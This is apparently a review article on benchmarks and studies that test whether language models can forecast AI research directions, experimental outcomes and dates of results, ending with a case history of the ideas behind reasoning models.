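A forecaster who needs a short list should therefore check how good the top of the ranking is. Impact4Cast's highest-ranked concept pairs collected more than 1,000 times the average number of citations. However, when Gu and Krenn ranked all 694 million pairs that had no link in January 2023, the top pair was "renewable energy" and "cancer cell", which they call a very high-risk bet. Both concepts are popular, but it is hard to say what a paper combining them would be about.

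### PreScience and forecasts in words

A forecaster can use a language model to describe the problem, method and experiment of a possible future paper, then compare that description with the papers that later appear.

Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PRESCIENCE*, built a benchmark from 98,000 arXiv papers in six AI-related categories. Papers from October 2023 to September 2024 are for training, and those from the following twelve months are for testing. The benchmark has seven tasks:

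- Write a future paper's title and abstract, given its "influential references", the earlier works on which it drew most.
- Name a paper's other authors, given the first author.
- Name the influential references, given the authors.
- Predict a paper's citations in its first twelve months.
- Predict which older papers later authors will draw on together with a given new one.
- Predict the change in each of 202 topics' share of papers.
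- Do the same for pairs of topics.

For the writing task, another language model rates the forecast's similarity to the real abstract from 1 to 10. Its rankings agreed with those of human experts almost as closely as the experts' rankings agreed with each other.

GPT-5 scored 5.64 on average, and a version that could also search the earlier literature scored 5.86. A random paper from the same arXiv category scored 1.27, while one of the target paper's references, submitted unchanged as the forecast, scored 4.31. The best system beat copying a reference by about a point and a half. Two small open models that the team trained for the task did slightly worse than copying.

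One success shows how much of an idea the references can reveal. A paper from September 2025 identified a direction in a language model's internal activity that marks questions the model cannot answer. The GPT-5 system proposed nearly the same idea under the title "Answerability Directions" and scored 9. But the references it received included one paper on whether language models know what they don't know and another on how models represent true and false statements as directions. Anyone told to combine those papers would already have been close to the idea.

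A real forecaster doesn't know which earlier papers researchers will build on, and predicting them turned out to be very hard. Systems ranked earlier papers and were scored on as many of their top choices as the new paper had influential references. Only 6 or 7 percent of those choices were right. The systems did much better at predicting co-authors, at 34 percent, largely because people tend to write with the same colleagues again.

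Predictions of topic growth were also only modestly accurate. The best method explained 17 percent of the variation in how topics' shares changed, and extending the past trend explained 15 percent. One method, which scored topics by their recent citations, ranked the changes best but misjudged their size so badly that predicting the same change for every topic would have been more accurate. Ofer and colleagues had also found changes in popularity hard to forecast.

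Ajith and colleagues also ran the models through a simulated year. The models chose authors and references, GPT-5 wrote the abstracts, and each invented paper was added to the literature that later papers could build on. The invented papers were less varied than real ones and became more alike as the simulated year went on. Errors of this kind would affect any forecast that uses predicted papers to predict further papers.

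### IdeaForecastBench

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) introduces IdeaForecastBench, a benchmark that withholds the future references from the models it tests. It covers 52 machine-learning topics, such as reinforcement learning and medical imaging, on twelve monthly dates from July 2024 to June 2025. Each combination of topic and date is one episode, for a total of 624. In each episode, a language model reads papers that were already public by that date and writes five ideas, each with a problem and an approach.

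The scoring uses papers on the same topic that appeared after the date, up to the end of the third month following. For a date of 1 July, this means 2 July to 31 October. A search program finds the ten later papers whose wording is closest to the idea. A second language model, the judge, then gives each paper three scores from 0 to 3:

- Problem (P): does the paper address the same problem?
- Method (M): does it use a similar technique?
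- Specificity (S): does it contain what was new in the idea?

A paper matches an idea if P + M is at least 5 and S is at least 2. Each paper can count for only one of the five ideas, so the same paper can't be counted five times for five versions of one idea.

In one example from October 2024, a model forecast an automated search for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. The search would plan its tactics and run over several turns of conversation. Two papers that month came close, both scoring 3 for the problem and 2 for the method. One gave its attacking program seven known attacks to choose from, and the judge gave it an S of 2, a match. In the other, the program discovered its strategies from scratch, and that paper's S of 1 was too low to match.

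The team compared several ways of presenting the literature to the model. In the simplest, the model reads up to 20 recent abstracts and writes its ideas. In the most successful, it first condenses extracts from up to 60 recent papers into a paragraph of about eight sentences, then forecasts from that paragraph alone. Summarising first raised the share of episodes with at least one match from 0.487 to 0.756 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and from 0.571 to 0.949 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

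The score of 0.949 counts one match in five attempts as a success, so it doesn't show near-perfect foresight. Of all the ideas that Qwen2.5-7B wrote from summaries, 53 percent matched. With summaries, the model also draws on three times as many papers and takes an extra step, so the experiment can't show that the summary itself helped.

### Vague forecasts match more papers

In the months after each date, between 153 and 221 new papers appeared on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. The forecast "researchers will filter out irrelevant documents before the model reads them" would probably match several of these papers. A more specific forecast, such as "researchers will train a filter on medical questions with contradictory sources", would be far more useful if it matched a paper, but it might match none.

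To measure this, Li and colleagues had a language model rate 832 forecasts for vagueness without showing it any later papers. The scale runs from 0 to 12. Among the most specific forecasts, 21 percent had found a match, compared with 41 percent of the vaguest. They present this mainly as a reason to distrust Qwen2.5's lead over GPT-4.1, but their figures raise the same doubt about summarising:

| Model | What it reads | Episodes with a match | Ideas that match | Vagueness |
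|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Recent abstracts | 0.487 | 0.149 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4.1 | Summary | 0.756 | 0.297 | 3.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Recent abstracts | 0.571 | 0.173 | 3.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Summary | 0.949 | 0.528 | 6.58 |

Both models wrote much vaguer forecasts from a summary than from abstracts. This is unsurprising, since a paragraph about a whole field omits most of the details that could make an idea specific. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models making safer predictions.

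Vagueness can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1 with summaries was about as vague as Qwen2.5-7B with abstracts, yet it found matches in many more episodes. The vaguest system, a forecaster trained by the team, found a match in only 54.5% of episodes. Separating the two effects would take an experiment that states the same idea at different levels of detail and scores each version against the same papers.

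The benchmark also lacks a naive baseline. None of its 21 configurations simply submits five recent papers as forecasts, the way PreScience submits references. Such a baseline might score well, because research groups often follow one paper with a similar one. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 0.756 score requires foresight.

### Judges and thresholds

The scores also depend on the judge. With a different language model as judge, GPT-4.1's score with summaries rose from 0.756 to 0.822, while the score of the team's own forecaster fell from 0.545 to 0.296. A technical fault may explain some of that fall, because the second judge returned no usable scores for the team's forecaster in 72 of the 624 episodes.

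Raising the required S from 2 to 3 had an even larger effect for one model, Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5-9B. By the first judge's count, it found a match in 53 percent of episodes under the usual rule and 5 percent under the stricter one. The second judge's figures were 50 and 19 percent, so the judges disagreed mainly under the stricter rule. Qwen2.5-7B's lead over GPT-4.1 shrank only from 19 to 16 percentage points under the stricter rule, but this doesn't show that its ideas were specific, because a paper can fully realise a vague idea.

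Human reviewers did not settle the matter either. In a study of an earlier version of the benchmark, eight members of the research group labelled 340 pairs of ideas and papers without seeing the judge's decisions. On the 30 pairs that more than one person labelled, their agreement was 0.135, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They accepted about 46 percent of the judge's matches. One expert had earlier accepted 90 percent, but only after reading the judge's reasons and reconsidering the disagreements.

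The annotators had brief instructions, while the judge had detailed ones with examples, which may partly explain the low agreement. Even so, "researchers took up this idea" is not yet a well-defined event, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing methods under one fixed rule than for estimating how often language models correctly predict research.

### Training models to write the next proposal

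A research proposal's similarity to later papers can be used to train models as well as to score proposals. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to write proposals that resemble later papers.

They started with papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2024. For each paper, language models extracted the research question, selected up to five cited works that had probably inspired it, and wrote a proposal that the paper's authors might have written before doing the research. The language models also wrote the reasoning that led from the cited works to the proposal. The team trained its models on 2,823 such examples and tested them on 819 papers from the 2025 conferences.

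The scoring method resembles IdeaForecastBench's. A search program finds the ten most similar papers from 2025, a language model rates how closely the proposal agrees with each, and the highest rating becomes the proposal's score. Training raised Qwen2.5-14B's average score from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100, a gain of 10.6 percent, and raised the scores of two smaller models by about 5 percent. Most of the larger model's gain came from interleaving the reasoning with the parts of the proposal. When trained on examples without reasoning, the model scored 65.1.

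Before training, Qwen2.5-14B scored 62.6 when given only the research question, almost as much as when given both the question and the cited works. Given only the cited works, it scored 51.3. The model therefore relied mainly on the question, which came from a paper published after the supposed forecast date. The team told the model that extracted the question to leave out the paper's key ideas, but choosing a good question is a large part of research. Their result shows that training helps a model guess how researchers will approach a known question, but it is little evidence that a model can predict which questions they will ask.

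Wang and colleagues also asked graduate students to compare the trained model's proposals with ones derived from real papers. Of the 60 pairs, a majority preferred the model's proposal in 25 and the paper-derived one in 25, with 10 ties. This is good evidence that the proposals are plausible, but it doesn't test foresight. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score favours mainstream and incremental work, because most conference papers contain such work. Training a model on this score may teach it to predict the consensus well and to avoid the unusual ideas that a forecaster would most like to hear about early.

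### Leakage through pretraining

Language models introduce a form of data leakage that older methods avoid. They are pretrained on an enormous collection of text, and if that text includes papers from the test period, the backtest partly measures memory. The same problem arises if a model learned from a blog post which technique became fashionable, even if it remembers none of the abstracts.

Restricting what the model reads during the test doesn't solve this, because the knowledge is already in the model. IdeaForecastBench also prompts the model not to use knowledge from after the forecast date, but a model can't reliably ignore such knowledge.

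Concept networks have been tested without training the models on the answers. Science4Cast ran in 2021 and asked contestants to forecast links between concepts up to 2020. Contestants could have looked up the answers, so the organisers replaced the concepts' names with numbers. Impact4Cast trained its neural network only on outcomes up to 2019, then tested it on 2022. But it took its concepts from preprints posted up to February 2023, so its list, like Science4Cast's, includes terms from papers published after the period the forecasts were based on.

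Of the three tests that use language models, PreScience is the best protected against training data that overlaps the test period. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 and GPT-5's in September 2024, just before the test period began. PreScience marks the models whose data ran later, and they showed no visible advantage. Among them, GPT-5.2 scored 5.60, slightly below GPT-5, and two Claude models scored about 5.0. A separate check by Ajith and colleagues also found that overlap made little difference.

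Li and colleagues checked IdeaForecastBench for contamination by comparing GPT-4.1's results on earlier months, which its training data may cover, with its results on months after its stated cut-off. The share of episodes with a match was 0.744 in the earlier months and 0.728 in the later ones. This is reassuring, but the difference could plausibly be between −0.05 and +0.09, and the two periods also differ in how many papers they contain. Li and colleagues rightly decline to call the benchmark free of contamination.

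The check does not cover Qwen2.5, which scored highest. But Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, so its training data cannot contain the target papers for the nine forecast dates from October onwards. The team could not confirm, however, that their own forecaster's training papers were separate from the test papers.

Wang and colleagues chose 2025 as their test year because of their models' training cut-offs. But they date papers by conference, and many papers at a spring 2025 conference were finished by the previous autumn. Some may have been online as preprints before Qwen2.5's release. This leak is probably small compared with the leak from the research question, which is taken from the future paper by design.

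Each new generation of models is trained on more recent papers, so it must be tested on a more recent period. PreScience's scripts can rebuild the dataset for any range of dates, but a fresh test period contains few papers and almost no citations at first.

The cleanest solution is to store forecasts before the papers exist and score them afterwards, as Li and colleagues recommend. Impact4Cast has come closest to this. Gu and Krenn published its ranking method in 2024, using data up to January 2023 to forecast three years ahead. That period has now ended, and the code and data are public, so anyone could check whether a paper has since connected renewable energy with cancer cells.

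## Forecasting which methods will work and when results will appear

A forecaster who correctly predicts what researchers will try next still has to judge whether it will work. Attempts to automate that judgement mostly use finished experiments. Researchers hide the outcome from a language model and ask it which of two methods did better, how large an improvement was, or when a result appeared.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

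*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark in which each item gives a research goal and two methods, and a language model must predict which method does better on more of the goal's tests. For example, the two methods might be jailbreaks, and the winner is the one that succeeds more often on most of the test sets.

The team made the pairs in four steps:

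1. A language model read papers from leading conferences on language, machine learning, vision and robotics, and extracted the methods compared in their results tables.
2. It summarised each method without mentioning any results. For an older method used as a comparison, it worked from the paper that introduced the method, since a rival's paper may describe it briefly or unfairly.
3. The team paired methods only within the same paper, where both had been run under the same conditions. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three tests.
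4. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11 to 2.5 percent.

This produced 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends. The training set had 6,000 older pairs.

The forecasting system first searches the literature. A language model writes a query, collects 15 arXiv papers from before June 2024, summarises them and discards the irrelevant ones, then repeats this until it has enough. At least one of the two ideas is new, so no earlier paper can have compared them, and the model instead searches for evidence about their components. On 600 of the pairs, reading whole papers raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 42 to 53 percent, while reading only abstracts lowered it to 39 percent. Abstracts usually leave out the experiments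 that show how much each component contributes.

The second part is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the 6,000 older pairs and their winners raised its accuracy on the test pairs from 51.9 to 77 percent. Training it to write out its reasoning first gave no gain. Fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5 on the same pairs raised its accuracy only from 45.0 to 53.7 percent, so the pairs probably contain no simple cue that any model could learn.

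### What the order rule does to chance

Language models often favour whichever option they read first. Wen and colleagues therefore asked about every pair of ideas twice, reversing the order the second time, and gave credit only if the model picked the right idea both times. A model that always picks the first option scores 0. One that guesses at random each time averages 25 percent, because it has to be right twice. To average 50 percent by guessing, a model would have to pick an idea at random and then choose the same idea when the order is reversed.

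The untrained models' scores of around 50 percent, which the team calls no better than random guessing, could therefore hide some skill. Suppose a model gives the same answer in both orders for 80 of 100 pairs and is right about 52 of those 80. It scores 52 percent, but its stable answers are right 65 percent of the time. Someone who followed the stable answers and tossed a coin for the other 20 pairs would expect to get 62 right.

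The team does not report how often the untrained models contradicted themselves. Some of the improvement from 52 to 77 percent may therefore come from greater consistency, which is useful, rather than from better judgement about research.

### Experts and unpublished ideas

To compare the system with people, the team recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 pairs. Of these experts, 68 percent had published on their assigned topic, and they spent about nine minutes on each judgement. Their majority answer was right for 48.9 percent of the pairs, compared with 64.4 percent for the system. The experts answered each pair only once, so guessing would have scored 50 percent, and the order rule, if anything, put the system at a disadvantage.

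However, those percentages represent 22 and 29 pairs out of 45, and a lead of seven pairs could be luck. Choosing the best expert on each topic with hindsight gives 27 pairs.

The more reliable finding is that the experts knew little about which ideas would work. On average, 75 percent of them agreed with the majority on a pair, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement between reviewers at a large AI conference. But if five people chose by tossing coins, an average of 69 percent would agree with the majority, so the experts agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance.

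The team also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, about half from language-processing researchers and half from an AI system. Experts had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. Excluding ties, the system correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases, or 63.6 percent. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time. The team does not report how often the new ideas won. If they usually lost, always predicting a win for the baseline might have been just as accurate.

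The fall from 77 to 64 percent may be due to the subject of the unpublished ideas rather than to their being unpublished. They were all about language models, and the system also scored 64 percent on published language-processing pairs. Both samples are too small to be sure.

### What published pairs leave out

The losing method in a published comparison is usually an earlier one that worked well enough to be published and used as a baseline. The system therefore learns to choose between two successful methods, while a forecaster reading new preprints wants to separate the few methods that will last from the many that won't. To learn that, the system would need examples of unpublished failures, which are missing from the data.

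Published comparisons also favour the new method. Researchers choose the tests, may tune their own method more carefully than the baseline, and have little reason to write the paper if their method loses. A model could exploit this bias by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their system was similarly accurate whether the newer idea had won or lost. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also had little effect on its accuracy.

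They then had a language model propose other shortcuts and kept 289 that they could test. On average, the system was right 81 percent of the time when a shortcut pointed to the winner and 69 percent when it pointed to the loser. It somewhat favoured complex and specialised ideas, but was still right about 61 percent of the time in the cases where a preference lowered its accuracy most.

These checks show that the system does more than follow one crude rule. They cannot show whether a method that does better in its own paper will also do better when other groups try it, because the labels come from that paper.

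### Learning from leaderboards

A follow-up study used leaderboards, which rank methods from many papers on one test. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected language-processing leaderboards from Papers with Code, a website that has since closed. They made 11,488 pairs of methods and grouped them by the difference between the two methods' scores. Because the methods in a pair usually come from different papers, the winner no longer depends on one group's choice of comparisons. However, the groups may have used different amounts of data or computing power, a problem Wen and colleagues had avoided by comparing methods from the same paper.

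The follow-up also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and used the same order rule. The table compares its results with those of Wen and colleagues:

| Test pairs | Model | Trained on past pairs? | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 1,585 pairs | GPT-4.1 | no | 51.9% |
| Wen and colleagues, 1,585 pairs | GPT-4.1 | yes | 77.0% |
| Language leaderboards, 869 pairs | Qwen3-8B | no | 25.3% |
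| Language leaderboards, 869 pairs | GPT-5 | no | 61.1% |
| Language leaderboards, 869 pairs | Qwen3-8B | yes | 77.1% |
| Other leaderboards, 2024 or later, 705 pairs | GPT-5 | no | 46.0% |
| Other leaderboards, 2024 or later, 705 pairs | Qwen3-8B | yes | 45.7% |

Mule and colleagues let the training and test ideas cover the same years, so the 77.1 percent is not a forecasting result. ETO's test of its growth forecasts has the same weakness. The model could learn, for example, that methods built on newer language models beat older methods. Most of the trained models did tend to favour newer ideas on the easiest pairs.

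The pairs from 2024 or later are a better test because both their date and their subjects, which include speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, are new to the trained model. That model did about as well as GPT-5, which had no special training. The best version, trained to reason before answering, reached 49.1 percent. Mule and colleagues put chance under the order rule at 25 percent, but guessing consistently would score 50 percent, so these scores show little skill unless the models often gave inconsistent answers.

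The same version also scored 67.5 percent, without searching the literature, on a set of pairs supplied by Wen and colleagues. None of those ideas were in its training data, so this is the follow-up's best evidence that some of what the model learned transfers to new ideas. But during training its written reasoning had shrunk to superficial remarks, such as calling one idea "more recent" even when the descriptions gave no dates. Such explanations are therefore not a reliable guide to why the model made a prediction.

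### Predicting the size of an improvement

A forecaster can know which method will win without knowing whether the improvement is large enough to matter. Park and colleagues (2025), cited by Mule and colleagues, estimate a benchmark score from a written description, without running the experiment. Researchers tried something similar on a large set of new experiments in an October 2026 study.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and several universities, ran 2,653 experiments in nine settings, using about 172,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Each setting fixes a starting model, a training or operating procedure and a test. An experiment changes something, such as the learning-rate schedule or the mix of training data, and measures how much the test score improves. A language model reads a description of the setting and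 the proposed change, then predicts the improvement. Because the team ran the experiments itself, the language models were unlikely to have seen the results in training.

The team mainly compared Claude Opus 5 working from general knowledge with the same model given records of past experiments in its prompt. They measured how closely the predicted ranking of the changes matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation and −1 is a reversed ranking.

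| Setting | Ranking, no records | Ranking, with records | Average error, no records | Average error, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small language model | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.029 bits per byte | 0.020 |
| Pretraining a diffusion language model | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.020 bits per byte | 0.009 |
| Teaching a model mathematics | 0.43 | 0.70 | 1.6 points | 0.9 |
| Reinforcement learning for coding | 0.48 | 0.62 | 6.0 points | 4.2 |
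| Speeding up a model's output | 0.54 | 0.88 | 13.2 tokens per second | 1.3 |

(Bits per byte measure how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.)

The model ranks changes better than it predicts the size of their effects. Its predictions for coding are off by 4.2 points on average, which would often make a useless change look good. The rankings still help decide which changes to run. When the team chose three of 16 proposed coding changes at random, the best of the three fell an average of 4.2 points short of the best available. Choosing by the model's predictions cut that gap to 2.2 points without records and 0.8 with them.

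Records from one setting also helped in others, though less. When models ranked experiments in each of five pretraining settings, records from the other four raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.73. A simple statistical method that looked up the most similar past experiments scored only 0.36, because the same change can have opposite effects in different settings. For example, it predicted that a variant of the training algorithm Muon would help, as similar changes had in other settings. But the target setting already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse. Claude Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without any records.

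### Do newer models need special training?

Newer general-purpose models are better at these tasks than the untrained models of 2024 and early 2025, but the improvement is uneven. GPT-5 scored 61 percent on the language leaderboards, compared with 41 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But GPT-5 did no better on pairs with wide gaps between the two methods than on close ones, whereas a model that understood why one method beats another would probably do better on the wide gaps. Neither study of paired ideas tested a model from 2026.

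Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models on one pretraining setting and found that records of similar experiments helped more than a better model or longer reasoning. Without records, the models' ranking scores ranged from −0.36 to 0.62, with Claude Opus 5 scoring highest. With records, they ranged from 0.64 to 0.90, so the weakest model with records beat the strongest without them. Letting Claude Opus 5 reason for longer raised its score only from 0.61 to 0.65.

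That is bad news for anyone who forecasts from public sources, because the records that helped so much describe the exact set-up and include the changes that failed, which papers seldom do. Without a company's experiment logs, outsiders can't build the kind of forecaster that the company could build for its own research. It is also unknown how well such forecasts work for the largest models, since the pretraining experiments used models with only 100 to 190 million parameters.

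### Whether, how and when

Forecasts can also address whether anyone will reach a stated result, and by when, which a choice between two given methods leaves out. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, test such forecasts with a benchmark called CUSP, which covers 4,760 results that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. Most come from the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The AI results come from lists of popular papers and from benchmark leaderboards.

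From the abstract of each paper, GPT-4o wrote up to four kinds of question, and another language model checked them:

- Will a method achieve this result by a given month?
- Which of four technical approaches will achieve it?
- What method would you propose?
- In which month will the result appear?

The team tested six models, the newest being GPT-5.4. On results published after its training data ended in August 2025, GPT-5.4 chose the right approach 79.2 percent of the time, where chance is 25 percent. It correctly predicted whether a result would occur 49.1 percent of the time, less than the 57 percent it would have scored by always answering "no". Its predicted dates were 9.5 months late on average, with a median of 6.5 months.

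For AI, Wu and colleagues' results combine events from before and after each model's training cut-off. The date score is 1 for the exact month and falls by about 10 percent for each month of error.

| Model | Right approach | Whether it would occur | Date score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 46.4% | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 60.2% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 52.0% | 45.7% | 0.40 |
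| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 54.3% | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.6% | 54.8% | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 | 33.2% | 37.7% | 0.55 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks better than chance at predicting whether an AI result would occur. But about 64 percent of the questions drawn from the AI sources had the answer "no", so it too did worse than always answering "no" would have. The study includes no Google model, and the models it does include are at least a generation old. Stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, have been released since.

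The high scores for choosing an approach depend on giving the model four options, because picking the most sensible one is easier than coming up with the options. When GPT-5.4 had to propose a method itself, a judge gave its proposals 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the method researchers later used. The multiple-choice question also states the problem and the result, and GPT-4o wrote the three wrong answers.

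### Why the yes-or-no questions are so hard

GPT-4o wrote the questions with the answer "no" by taking a real result and raising a number or adding a condition. One altered question asked whether any AI system would reach 90 percent on the Aider Polyglot coding test by June 2025, when the top scores were in the mid-80s. A model has to tell real results from slightly more ambitious versions of them to score well. GPT-5.4 could hardly do this. Across all disciplines, it answered "yes" to 64 percent of the real results and 60 percent of the altered ones.

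The test itself causes some of the failure. An altered claim about a paper counts as false because the paper's abstract does not support it, even though another group may have achieved what it describes. Each real claim has a deadline in the month its result appeared, so a forecaster who expects the result two months later is marked wrong.

The proportion of "yes" answers is also artificial. Very few specific results listed in advance would appear by the stated month, so a sensible forecaster would answer "no" to nearly all of them. In one example, GPT-5.4 gave this reason for doubting a narrow finding about opioid drugs, which turned out to be real. The questions show that the models can't pick out small differences between claims, but provide little evidence of how well the models would assess a broader claim, such as whether any system will pass 50 percent on a given test next year.

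People did better in a smaller test. On questions about 100 AI events, participants were right 73 percent of the time about whether a result would occur and 67 percent about the approach, while GPT-4o, given the same evidence, scored 52.5 and 40 percent. But GPT-4o had the oldest training data of the six models, and the participants answered after many of the events had happened. They were told to skip anything they recognised, but they could still have used a general sense of how the field had developed. The experts in the study of paired ideas, who also knew their subjects, did no better than chance.

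### Are the forecasts really late?

All six language models in Wu and colleagues' study gave dates that were late on average, by between 5 and 36 months. The researchers conclude that language models are too conservative about scientific progress. But every event with a date in the study had happened by March 2026, and that alone would make even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look late. If the bias were real, a forecaster could correct for it by moving every date earlier.

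Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2024 estimates when 40 results will appear. Ten will appear in each year from 2025 to 2028, spread evenly, but she cannot tell in what order. Her best single estimate for each is the average date, the start of 2027, and her average error over all 40 is zero.

A study that ends in December 2025 includes only the first ten. They appeared in mid-2025 on average, so her forecasts look 18 months late. The other 30 will appear in mid-2027 on average, so her forecasts for them are six months early. Across all 40, the errors cancel out (10 × 18 = 30 × 6), but the study ends before the early forecasts can be included.

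GPT-5.4's headline error has the same problem, because it comes from results that appeared in only seven months, from September 2025 to March 2026. A forecast for such a result could be years too late, but no more than about six months too early unless the model predicted a month before its training data ended. On average, GPT-5.4 predicted August 2026. A forecaster who thought each result equally likely to appear in any month from September 2025 to July 2027 would give the same average, and that is not an obviously pessimistic view of a difficult result.

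The wording of some questions makes forecasts even later. One leaderboard question asks by which date "in the future" a system will reach 21.6 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but a system had already reached that score in June 2025. A model that assumes it is now 2026 can answer correctly only by ignoring the words "in the future".

Comparisons between models also suggest that the date score rewards guesses that happen to fall within the study period. Llama 3.3 had the best date score and the smallest average error, but the worst results on the other two tasks in the AI table. Its dates clustered around mid-2025 regardless of the question. Wu and colleagues note that always giving the average date of the later events would have beaten every model, with a score of 0.86 on GPT-5.4's questions. Nobody could have known that average in advance, though, and any date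 near the middle scores well when all the events fall within seven months.

The models' dates may well be too late, but these data cannot show whether they really are late or only look late because events that had not happened yet were left out. Telling the models that each event occurred by March 2026 would remove this effect, but they would then be dating a known success. A better test for forecasters would fix a list of claims in advance, ask for the probability that each comes true by several dates, and include the claims that never come true in the score. If the claims given a 30 percent chance by March 2026 came true about 30 percent of the time, the forecasts would not be late.

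Wu and colleagues have started something similar with a "time capsule" of questions about events after April 2026. In one that has already resolved, models had to predict when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, would rise from 79.6 to 83 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83 percent in May 2026, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This is better evidence than the main study that the models' forecasts are too late, but it is one case, and the first questions to resolve will tend to be those where progress was unusually fast.

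Questions with a fixed date avoid that problem, because they resolve on that date however fast progress is. In April 2026, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam without tools such as web search was 56.8 percent. The six models' forecasts for October 2026 ranged from 59 percent (DeepSeek R1) to 68 percent (GPT-OSS-20B), with GPT-5.4 at 63 percent. Those forecasts can be scored this month.

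## What published papers showed before past advances in capability

The forecasts discussed so far could be scored in large batches, but the advances that changed what AI systems could do are too few for that. The best evidence about them comes from case histories, which compare what anyone could have read beforehand with what happened. In hindsight, it is nearly always possible to find a paper that seems to have predicted an advance, so a fair history has to include the dates, what the papers left open, and roughly how many equally promising papers led to no advance.

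### Reasoning models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The main ideas behind it had become public between one month and almost three years earlier.

Researchers had already let models write intermediate calculations on a "scratchpad", mainly for working through programs, according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) showed that large models could do something similar without extra training. The user puts a few examples in the prompt with every step written out, and the model then writes out its own steps for a new question. Eight such examples raised the score of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 18 to 57 percent. That beat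 a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on such problems and paired with a second model to pick the best answer.

Two months later, *STaR* (2022) used written reasoning as training data:

1. The model solves problems step by step.
2. Where its answer is wrong, it sees the right answer and writes reasoning that leads to it.
3. The researchers train the model on the reasoning that reached right answers, including the reasoning from step 2.
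4. They repeat the process with the improved model.

This improved results on mathematical and verbal reasoning. However, the model has to get some answers right before it can learn from them, and GPT-2 was too weak to start even on arithmetic. The method also works poorly on yes-or-no questions, because a model often reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

In May 2023, OpenAI researchers published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, for which they trained a model to judge each step of a mathematical solution. In August 2024, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* measured how much a model's answers improve with more computing power per question. Its experiments included searching for solutions that a step-level judge rated highly and having the model revise its own answers. Matching the method to the question's difficulty was more than four times as efficient as sampling many answers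 and keeping the best. On questions that a small model sometimes got right, the extra computing power could make it outperform a model 14 times as large.

A careful reader in August 2024 could have inferred that a company would combine these ideas and that the result would be strongest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) say in *AI 2027*, a scenario of the near future, that in August 2021, before Wei and colleagues' paper, one of them had already predicted the rise of chain-of-thought and of extra computing at answer time. They add that he also got many things wrong.

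### The size and date of the gain

The papers gave much less help with the size of the improvement. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared GPT-4o with two versions of o1, only the weaker of which it released that day:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview (released) | o1 (not yet released) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a maths competition, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Codeforces programming contests, percentile among people | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
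| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |

Nobody could have worked out these numbers from a statement such as "better than a model 14 times as large on some questions". A reader who kept following GSM8K, the test that had made chain-of-thought famous, would have missed the jump, because by 2024 the best models all scored too high on it to be distinguished. The gains were also uneven. Human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some language tasks, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* describes the model's scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as only modest.

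The release date of o1 was no easier to predict. OpenAI released it about 32 months after the paper on chain-of-thought prompting, 30 months after *STaR*, 16 months after the paper on step-level verification and one month after the study of computing at answer time. A reader who was convinced by the 2022 papers and allowed a year for a company to act on them would have wrongly expected a product in 2023 and probably been discouraged by 2024. The last paper came out so close to the release that OpenAI must have done most of o1's training before it appeared.

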